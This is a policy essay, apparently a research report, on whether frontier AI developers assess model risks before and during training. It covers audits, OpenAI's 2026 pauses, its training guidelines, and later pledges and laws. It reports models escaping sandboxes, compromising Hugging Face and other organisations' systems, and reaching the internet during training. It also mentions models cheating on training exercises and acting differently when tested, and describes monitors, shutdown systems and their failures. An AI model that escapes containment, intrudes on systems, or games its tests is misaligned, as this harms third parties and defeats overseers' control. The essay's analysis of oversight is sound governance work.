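A more precise tracker would be feasible. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used public disclosures to score sixteen companies' behaviour on each of the eight promises the White House obtained in 2023. The average score was 52% overall, but only 17% for the promise to protect model weights. A single grade would have hidden this failure, and a single grade for paragraph I could hide a similar one. A tracker could instead give separate marks for assessment before training, during training and before deployment. For many companies, the first two marks would probably be "unknown".

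### Reviews by outsiders with access

Outsiders could fill in more of those marks if companies let them see internal records. In a third-party compliance review, an independent organisation checks whether a company has followed its own framework. Stelling and colleagues treat such a review as a partial substitute for firm public promises, because a reviewer can verify what the company does even if its published commitments are vague. They argue that without independent auditing, outsiders cannot distinguish a careful company that writes little from one that makes detailed promises and ignores them.

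G42 scored highest on the criterion for external auditors, with 90%. It committed to annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic scored 75% for promising third-party reviews about once a year. OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of whether it follows its framework as a whole. Amazon also scored 50%, and no other company scored above 25%.

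Anthropic limited its reviews to procedure, so the reviewer would not judge whether the company had assessed the risks correctly. This is a serious gap in general, but it matters less for the training clause, because the timing of a test is largely a procedural question. A reviewer could compare the dates of tests with the dates of training runs and the compute used at each point. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, the reviewer could have checked whether a comprehensive assessment followed each fourfold increase in effective compute.

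This works only if the framework contains a rule the company could break. A reviewer could confirm that Amazon did some testing during training, but not that it did enough, and would have no timing rule to check at Cohere. Companies would need to adopt clearer timing rules or let reviewers judge for themselves whether the timing was appropriate.

Stelling and colleagues note that a company can promise an outside audit and then choose auditors without enough expertise or independence. In its latest survey, the Future of Life Institute began asking companies about their outside evaluators' financial ties, role in governance and commercial dependence on the company. The institute also recommends an independent audit for Google DeepMind and a way to audit Meta's safety framework.

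Stelling and colleagues checked whether twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their results without interference, and all twelve scored zero. Even a capable and independent reviewer who found that a company had skipped its tests might therefore be unable to publish the finding.

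## What companies are known to have done before and during training

Outsiders learn what a company did with an unfinished model mainly from the company, when it reports on the finished model or explains something that went wrong. Journalists, former employees and a few outside testers fill in some of the rest. Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns OpenAI, which had two serious security incidents that year, stopped part of its training after each, and published accounts of what it had done. This is weak evidence of how OpenAI compares with the other signatories, because a company that tested every checkpoint and had no incidents might have told the public less.

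### Tests of unfinished models

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, reporting how they tested it and what they found. In the card for its o1 series, OpenAI said that outside red-teamers had used snapshots from different stages of training between early August and mid-September 2024. For the o1 model itself, they also had access to snapshots from October. OpenAI asked these experts to search freely for risks in their own fields.

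This is good evidence that outsiders tested a model before OpenAI had finished training it. But the snapshots also differed in how far along their safeguards were, so they probably came from post-training. They aren't evidence either way about whether OpenAI assessed the models during pre-training.

In a case from July 2026, OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations missed new kinds of failure in a model trained to work for a long time on hard, open-ended problems. Staff saw the failures during limited use inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring that follows the model's whole course of action. It then restored limited access.

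OpenAI explained the failures by saying that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If so, a quick test of a checkpoint is a poor guide to how such a model will behave, even if the company runs the test on schedule. The case also supports METR's argument that internal use carries its own risks, since OpenAI's staff discovered the failures by using the model.

On 7 August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Although the evidence was preliminary, the company required its strictest security for work involving Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools, including uses outside training and evaluation.

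Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that during testing, Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other systems after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection.

| Company | Model | Stage | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 series, 2024 | Snapshots from several stages of training, probably late ones | Outside red-teamers had access from August 2024 |
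| OpenAI | Long-running model, July 2026 | Limited internal use | Existing evaluations had missed some failures, and OpenAI paused access |
| OpenAI | Astra, August 2026 | In development, before release | Preliminary evidence of "Critical" cybersecurity skills |
| Anthropic | Unnamed models, 2026 | Testing | Models gained unauthorised access to other systems |

None of these cases is clearly an assessment made before or during pre-training. They also do not show whether Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI tested their own models any earlier.

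### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI said that during testing, some of its models had escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop a model's actions from affecting anything outside. The models compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Astra was not involved.

The incident happened during a test, which complicates the case for early assessment. To find out whether an unfinished model has a dangerous skill, a company must give it a chance to use that skill. If the containment is poor, the test can cause the kind of harm it was meant to warn of. A company that tests more often therefore needs to have better security in place earlier.

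OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed each kind of work to decide what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

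OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when the company explained this on 18 August. It was conducting smaller training runs and evaluations first, to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Shevlane and colleagues gave similar advice in 2023, recommending that developers experiment on small versions before a large run. This pause is the clearest known example of a signatory holding back a planned training run until it had assessed the risks. However, the run was a later stage of training, so OpenAI presumably already had a base model.

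Fortune pointed out that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development once it reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI only partly paused Astra's development. Many training runs and tests remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, but others continued because they already met the new requirements. The partial pause may well comply with the framework, which allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, though OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were adequate.

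The company also disclosed that it had not previously monitored every training run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. The new system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at each token, or small piece of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

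OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it covers. This extra computation gives companies a reason to want discretion over when and how closely to monitor a training run. It also makes OpenAI's decision to require monitoring more informative than a promise that requires no resources to keep.

Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking measures such as releasing models to selected partners first or slowing some releases, but it mentioned a pause in work only at OpenAI. Neither company had stopped work altogether. Companies can respond differently to similar incidents when each decides for itself what is appropriate.

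### The second pause

On 20 September, a model in a reinforcement-learning run at OpenAI got around the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report on the incident. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then decided to pause other work on its most capable models until it had done more red-teaming and confirmed that it had closed the gap.

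The scope of the pause is slightly unclear. OpenAI listed training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", where inference means running a model to get output. The phrase "with tool-use" could apply only to inference or to all three. If it applies to all three, OpenAI could have continued pre-training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of data and does not use tools.

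OpenAI already had a safety case for this work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, but OpenAI applied the idea to a model still in training. OpenAI's argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

The first assumption was false. The second seems to have held, since Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown system failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours after the alert.

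In August, OpenAI had said that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, the run continued for about five times as long as it should have.

A written safety argument is only as reliable as its assumptions, and in this incident one of them proved wrong, so the argument did not prevent the failure. It still made the failure easier to understand, because OpenAI could identify the wrong assumption and stop other work that depended on it.

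A model's abilities also change during training, unlike those of a finished product, so a network restriction that contains it in the first week may not contain it in the fifth. As the model improves, a company would have to revisit its argument that the model is contained, much as it would repeat a capability evaluation.

### How the September guidelines decide whether a run goes ahead

OpenAI published its training guidelines on 28 September, eight days after the incident. They require the training team to write a safety argument before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run.

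One part of the argument should cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended. Staff and automated tools review the training data, and AI agents look for faulty exercises that would let a model earn high scores by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, which would make the test results less reliable.

The team must also explain how it will contain and monitor the model. OpenAI wants several layers of security around the sandbox and the research systems that host it, with continuous red-teaming to find weaknesses. It also wants tamper-proof records of what models do in training, in evaluations and in internal use, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. The monitoring should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible.

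The dissenting report from another team and the training team's reply leave a written record, so leaders can't later claim that nobody raised the problem.

Under the guidelines, three leaders can each veto a run: the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

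That power only helps if someone is willing to use it, but all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and the leader responsible for a training run has an interest in finishing it. OpenAI tries to counter this by holding senior leaders responsible for the safety argument and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. The Safety and Security Committee, an internal oversight body, should also be able to read the argument, and auditors should have enough access to check it.

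Pausing a training run automatically when staff don't answer an alert protects against their being asleep, busy or reluctant to interrupt an expensive run, but only if the mechanism works, and it failed on 20 September.

Under the guidelines, after a serious case of misaligned behaviour, researchers also repeat or alter parts of the training to find the cause. They send regular updates to colleagues, who can apply to see the original records. OpenAI would notify any affected third parties as soon as possible and publish its conclusions when the investigation ends. DoNews' *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output and remove its effects where necessary. Companies often use one model's output to build another, so a problem could otherwise carry over to later models.

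This procedure, which OpenAI set for itself, has much more demanding rules for training than the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's document on legal compliance. That framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

### What was in force when training resumed

On 23 October, about four weeks after the first reports of the pause, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had tightened security and barred internet access. OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in widely used software.

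OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in research need stronger containment than those customers use, because models in research may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. An early checkpoint may be less capable than the released model but also less well behaved, so a company can't assume the finished model is the more dangerous one.

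OpenAI built an offline environment for training and testing, and used its strongest models to attack it. These red-teaming agents found ways out of hardened systems and new routes to the internet. The results suggest the extra testing was worth the delay, but they also make it hard to be confident that no other weaknesses remained.

OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on 9 November, according to its *Safety* news page. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and that a model's output ends within 35 seconds when staff order a research workload to stop.

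The 35 seconds and the two and a half hours in September measure different things. The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, and much of the delay in September may have come before anyone gave it. The automatic stop matters more for a delay like that.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of reinforcement learning with tools | Required by August 2026 for OpenAI's more capable models |
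| Offline training | In force when training resumed in October |
| Automatic stop if a model reaches the internet | In force by November, after the earlier shutdown system failed in September |
| Written safety argument, dissent and leaders' vetoes | OpenAI was putting them into effect in September |
| Automatic pause after an unanswered alert | OpenAI was putting it into effect in September |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | A long-term aim |
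| A framework that codifies the guidelines | OpenAI was still writing it in September |

The technical controls were easier for OpenAI to put in place than the system for making decisions, but they are also narrower. An offline environment limits what a model can do during training. OpenAI still needs capability evaluations to determine whether the model has become too dangerous to keep training, and someone who will act on the results.

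### A threshold declared on a forecast

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI that accelerates AI progress. It made the statement in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The threshold applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic based its judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

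This is an unusually clear case of a company assessing a risk before the models that would pose it exist. Anthropic's forecast was enough by itself to meet the threshold, so the company could prepare safeguards earlier, without waiting to confirm the forecast on a finished model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, a worrying forecast leads to a test during development.

The approach can also produce false alarms, since forecasts of AI capabilities are often wrong. That may be acceptable for this kind of risk, because a false alarm leads Anthropic to add safeguards sooner than it had to, while waiting for proof could mean its models are already speeding up the research before the safeguards are ready.

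There was some outside evidence that progress had accelerated. Five days earlier, METR had published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

Anthropic's declaration concerns the general pace of progress rather than a particular model, so it is not a risk assessment for a training run and does not settle whether the next run should begin. Meeting the threshold would not necessarily delay a run either, because under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic firmly commits to delay only if there is also clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. That evidence would be hard to find when several companies are close behind one another.

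At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry agree on a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open where the threshold would be and how a company would pass the check.

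OpenAI suggested using perplexity, among other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. OpenAI said it had decided to publish how its own scores had changed over time, which could give outsiders a rare view of progress during pre-training. However, given what Lourie and colleagues found about text prediction, perplexity could not replace tests of dangerous skills.

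### What the companies' own accounts leave out

In its posts about its incidents, OpenAI made several unflattering admissions, such as the gap in monitoring and the false assumption in its safety case. These make the posts more believable than a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously, although OpenAI still chose what to disclose.

*The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed security warnings to top executives months before the models escaped (reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives told them that testing had to go as quickly as possible so that the company could release its models on time. OpenAI's August post described the new safeguards at length but did not mention these warnings.

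Given the warnings reported in the story, it seems that OpenAI could have acted before the first pause but prioritized its release schedule. A reader of the August post alone could conclude that the company had encountered a new danger and responded quickly. Shevlane and colleagues had anticipated the pressure to meet a release schedule when they advised companies not to promise customers or investors a model by a particular date.

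The written dissent in the September guidelines might have helped, since the training team would have had to answer the warnings. But it depends on employees feeling free to criticise their colleagues' work. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had co-led the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had acted within the company's norms at the time and had not leaked information to the press. They warned that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, because nobody knew what was now allowed. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, but the effect on the remaining staff matters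 either way, because a dissenting report is much less useful when the employee writing it is afraid.

Company disclosures are therefore better evidence that something happened than that nothing did. When OpenAI says it held back a training run at considerable cost, there is little reason to doubt that the delay took place. When a company says nothing about assessing a model before pre-training, it may have skipped the assessment or kept it confidential. Under paragraph VII, companies are supposed to be open about this, but nobody can force them to be.

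### Outside assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give some outsiders more direct access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

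The right to publish addresses a weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in 2025, when none of the twelve companies promised to let evaluators report without interference. METR soon used this right to publish an estimate of how much research had accelerated, along with its conclusion that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Redactions still seriously limit what the public can check. In its November assessment, METR said that Anthropic had withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore had METR's judgement but little of the evidence behind it. That is better than having only Anthropic's judgement, because METR could see the redacted material itself.

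OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much narrower access.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope of the work, which may be narrower than the access Altman had promised.

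A Wallstreetcn headline from 23 September, linked from 卜's report, describes a new OpenAI measure allowing third parties to assess safety during training and development. An assessor's agreement with OpenAI determines whether it can examine an unfinished model. An assessor limited to finished models could do excellent work and still not learn whether OpenAI had assessed those models before they were finished.

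METR has already examined more than finished products at Anthropic. It used internal data to study how quickly the company was developing new models, which is different from checking a particular training run. For a run at either company, an assessor could compare the dates of the risk assessment and the start of training, and see whether anyone had raised objections and what the company did about them. Most of this could be published without revealing how the model works.

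## Whether later pledges and laws require assessment before training

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies signed or helped to write three new sets of promises, and by then several governments had passed laws on frontier AI. None of these promises or laws clearly requires a company to assess the risks of a planned model before training it. Several cover the training run itself, and some give people outside the company a role in checking.

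| Text | Stage of training covered | Qualifications | Who decides when to assess | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, paragraph I (2024) | Before and during | "As appropriate" | The company | Nobody |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September 2026) | During | None, but no schedule either | The company | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | During, for shutdown mechanisms | "As appropriate", for outside evaluation | National authorities, if they have set standards | The same authorities and outside evaluators |
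| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | None in the ten headline principles | Broad statements of values | The company | Nobody |
| European code, Measure 1.2 | During | Only light tests before the full assessment | The company, which must justify its choice | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | None directly | Depends on the company's own framework | The company | State authorities |
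| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Development | Three conditions, including a minimum amount of compute | Not specified | The science minister |
| OpenAI's proposal (November 2026) | Probably before each threshold | Thresholds not yet set | Not specified | Not specified |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All six companies had signed the Seoul Commitments. Trump published the document as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using "Super Intelligence" as his preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

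In the first of the accord's four layers, the companies promise controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.

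This is firmer than paragraph I in one respect, because the words "as appropriate" do not apply to monitoring during training. It is also a new promise for xAI and NVIDIA, whose own frameworks had no rule on when to test. But the first layer does not mention the period before training, and it sets no schedule. The signatories also agreed at Seoul to judge how much harm a model might do, and a company could monitor a model's abilities without ever doing that.

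The wording about breaking into systems followed several incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The companies were therefore promising to watch for a problem that had already occurred, much of it during testing.

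The other three layers are for checking the controls. An internal audit team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

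The board committee could make a real difference by hearing directly from auditors, because security warnings could then reach it without going through the managers responsible for the release schedule. When OpenAI employees warned executives about security before the first incident, the executives were trying to release models on time.

The audits are more limited, because the company decides what its controls are meant to do. If it plans a single test at the end of pre-training, an auditor could confirm that the test took place and find nothing wrong. The four layers, as Mascellino summarises them, don't include publishing the auditors' findings. His summary also doesn't mention the Seoul Commitments.

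Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also said it was very hard for anyone to "get into these models" because they are so complex, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to let outside auditors do so. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and its text leaves open whether the measures will become law. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

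On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluations by 31 December, and to have internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The auditors may therefore start a month before the controls they are supposed to audit are in place.

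LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes the accord itself as "nonbinding".

The companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). This work may matter most for training. A common standard would be the natural place to specify how often a company must test a model during a run, and it would give the auditors something more definite to check.

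### The Paris Declaration

The leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* in November 2026 (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It credits the Seoul Commitments, among other efforts, with laying the groundwork for cooperation, but it does not repeat the promise in paragraph I.

Five of the companies had signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Britain signed the declaration, but South Korea, its co-host at Seoul, did not. Eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories, including Amazon and every signatory from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed neither this declaration nor the White House accord.

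Developers commit to having fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This promise is not qualified by "as appropriate", and it covers internal use, which the Seoul text left unclear. It also addresses a known weakness, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown had failed in September. The commitment is notable for Mistral, which had no published safety framework in June.

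The declaration is much weaker on finding out whether a run should be stopped than on being able to stop it. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that shows outsiders only finished models could reply that this is its existing practice. Developers merely "recognize the importance" of monitoring new capabilities in real time.

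The declaration gives governments a larger role than the Seoul Commitments do. Its signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised "across the model lifecycle", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. If a government adopted a standard requiring a risk assessment before each large training run, a company that had signed could hardly refuse on the grounds that it considered the assessment inappropriate. Where no such standard exists, this pledge does not require the company to do one. The pledge also begins with "We", so it could mean that companies will comply, that governments will make them comply, or both.

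The declaration addresses the period before training only indirectly. It says that incentives "can be used" to encourage attention to safety from the design phase onwards. This wording permits governments to act but does not require anyone to assess a planned model.

Two of its other provisions could still help outsiders learn what happens during training. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. If that format included the date of each test and the checkpoint tested, readers could see whether a company had waited until the model was finished to test it. Governments also promised confidential channels for employees to report serious risks, and an employee may be the only person able to reveal that a company skipped an assessment.

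### The Dumfries House Principles

The third pledge has the least to do with training. King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and confidential talks over the autumn produced ten principles. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the talks, published the principles on 4 December. Its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. It mentions the foundation's part in preparing for the Bletchley summit but not Seoul.

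None of the ten headline principles in Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) refers to training or to risk assessment. The closest are "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and the principle that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". A prudent company would presumably consider a model's risks before building it, but so would a company that took paragraph I of the Seoul commitments seriously, and that paragraph explicitly mentions assessment before training.

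Another principle is that people should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions, as The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) also reports. According to Thesis9, the practical advice attached to this principle is to let people appeal to a human when AI is involved in important decisions in areas such as health and justice. This advice seems to concern how people use AI more than how companies build it, though the principle could also cover the decision to start a very large training run.

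It isn't clear whether any company has promised to follow the principles. LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft signatories, whereas the Ditchley Foundation says people from these companies and Amazon contributed as participants. Thesis9 argues that campaigners and journalists could still quote the principles back at the companies. That might work against a product that manipulates children, but the principles are too general to show that a company should have tested a model earlier.

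Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. The main weakness of paragraph I is that it leaves such decisions to the companies.

### Whether law has replaced the promise

European rules come closest to turning paragraph I into a legal duty. Under Measure 1.2 of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice, a company runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. At a minimum, it must carry out a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. The company chooses the trigger points, but it must describe and justify them in its framework, which the European Commission can examine. A company could hardly justify having no trigger point during a training run that lasts for months. A company that rejects the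 code must show that it meets the AI Act's requirements another way.

The lighter evaluations need a model to test, so they can't take place before training. However, the Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a set amount of training compute, and it may learn this when it plans the run. This is one of the items Belfield wanted companies to disclose, but a notification about compute is not a judgement of risk.

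California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also give the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law therefore covers models that the public cannot yet use, but it does not require developers to assess a model before or during training.

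SB 53 can still make a company's own timing rule enforceable. If a company's framework under the law promises tests during training, skipping them could lead to a penalty. When a company makes an important change to its framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days, much as the signatories agreed to do at Seoul.

This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise. In its document explaining how it meets California's rules, OpenAI says only that risk assessment "may take place" during development. The stricter procedures for its training runs are in separate guidelines that it issued in September, so California may have no power to enforce them.

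Other governments are following a similar course, according to the ZDNet Korea article *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, requires companies to publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Australia plans to require independent evaluations and create a dedicated regulator. It announced the plan after OpenAI told it in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website. Australia has not yet decided which models the law will cover or when it will apply.

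South Korea's law is closer to the commitments its government helped negotiate in 2024. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks while they develop and operate AI, as 김 explains. They must also have a system for monitoring and responding to incidents, and submit the results of all this to the science minister. Unlike paragraph I, the article is legally binding and names an official to receive the results.

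The duty applies only to a system that was trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, uses the most advanced AI technology, and raises concern that it could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

The first condition probably rules out a duty to assess before training, because the threshold applies to the total computation already used. Suppose a company plans a five-month run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At a steady pace, the model would reach the threshold after two and a half months, and until then the company could argue that Article 32 did not apply. The third condition is also a problem, because a company has to judge how much harm a system might do before it can know whether it must assess the risk.

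California's SB 53 counts the computation a developer intends to use, so a company can fall under the law as soon as it starts training a large model. But the law's main duties apply later, at deployment or during internal use. South Korea's law requires risk assessment during development, but the requirement may not apply until much of the training is over. A law that combined California's definition with South Korea's duty would be much closer to the Seoul commitment.

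Britain, the other host, has moved more slowly. In July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, the new government said in the King's Speech that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. In December 2026, Thesis9 still described binding British rules as only a possibility. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to press for international "guardrails", and has warned that waiting for the group's summit in November 2027 would be too slow.

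British officials suggested more than three years ago that companies justify large training runs to governments in advance, but this is still only advice. So Britain has not replaced the promise made at Seoul with a law. The government has also signed the Paris Declaration, which commits it to overseeing standards that it has not yet made binding.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 for shared thresholds could require an assessment before training, depending on the details. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people.

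Their first principle is that these limits should loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Their second is that passing each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

Under the Seoul Commitments, each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI wants developers to use the same thresholds. The word "demonstrating" also suggests that a company would have to convince someone else. OpenAI argues that a cautious company can otherwise fall behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its promise to pause alone.

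The pause example also suggests that the proposal covers training, not just release. If so, a company that expected its next model to cross a threshold would have to show adequate safeguards before it started training, or at least before training took the model past the threshold.

OpenAI calls the proposed measure, perplexity, its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is a poor test of danger, but developers can forecast it from smaller models much more reliably than they can forecast particular skills. A company could therefore use a perplexity threshold to determine, before a run begins, whether it needs a fuller assessment.

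It could also miss some models that matter, because two models with the same perplexity after pre-training may differ greatly after post-training. Developers would also have to measure perplexity on the same text for their scores to be comparable.

The main objection is that OpenAI's proposal omits the most important details. Constantin points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies follow it, or what would happen if one did not. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because OpenAI has named a measure and said that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But without a number, no training run could break the rule, and evolving limits would do little to restrain companies that can decide when to loosen them.

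*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* separates two decisions the proposal would require. A score could show when a model needs closer examination, but reviewers would still have to judge whether people can monitor the model well enough for development to continue. An agreement would need to name those reviewers and say who could order a pause. Paragraph I doesn't specify these details either, and they would be harder to settle in an agreement among competitors than in a law.
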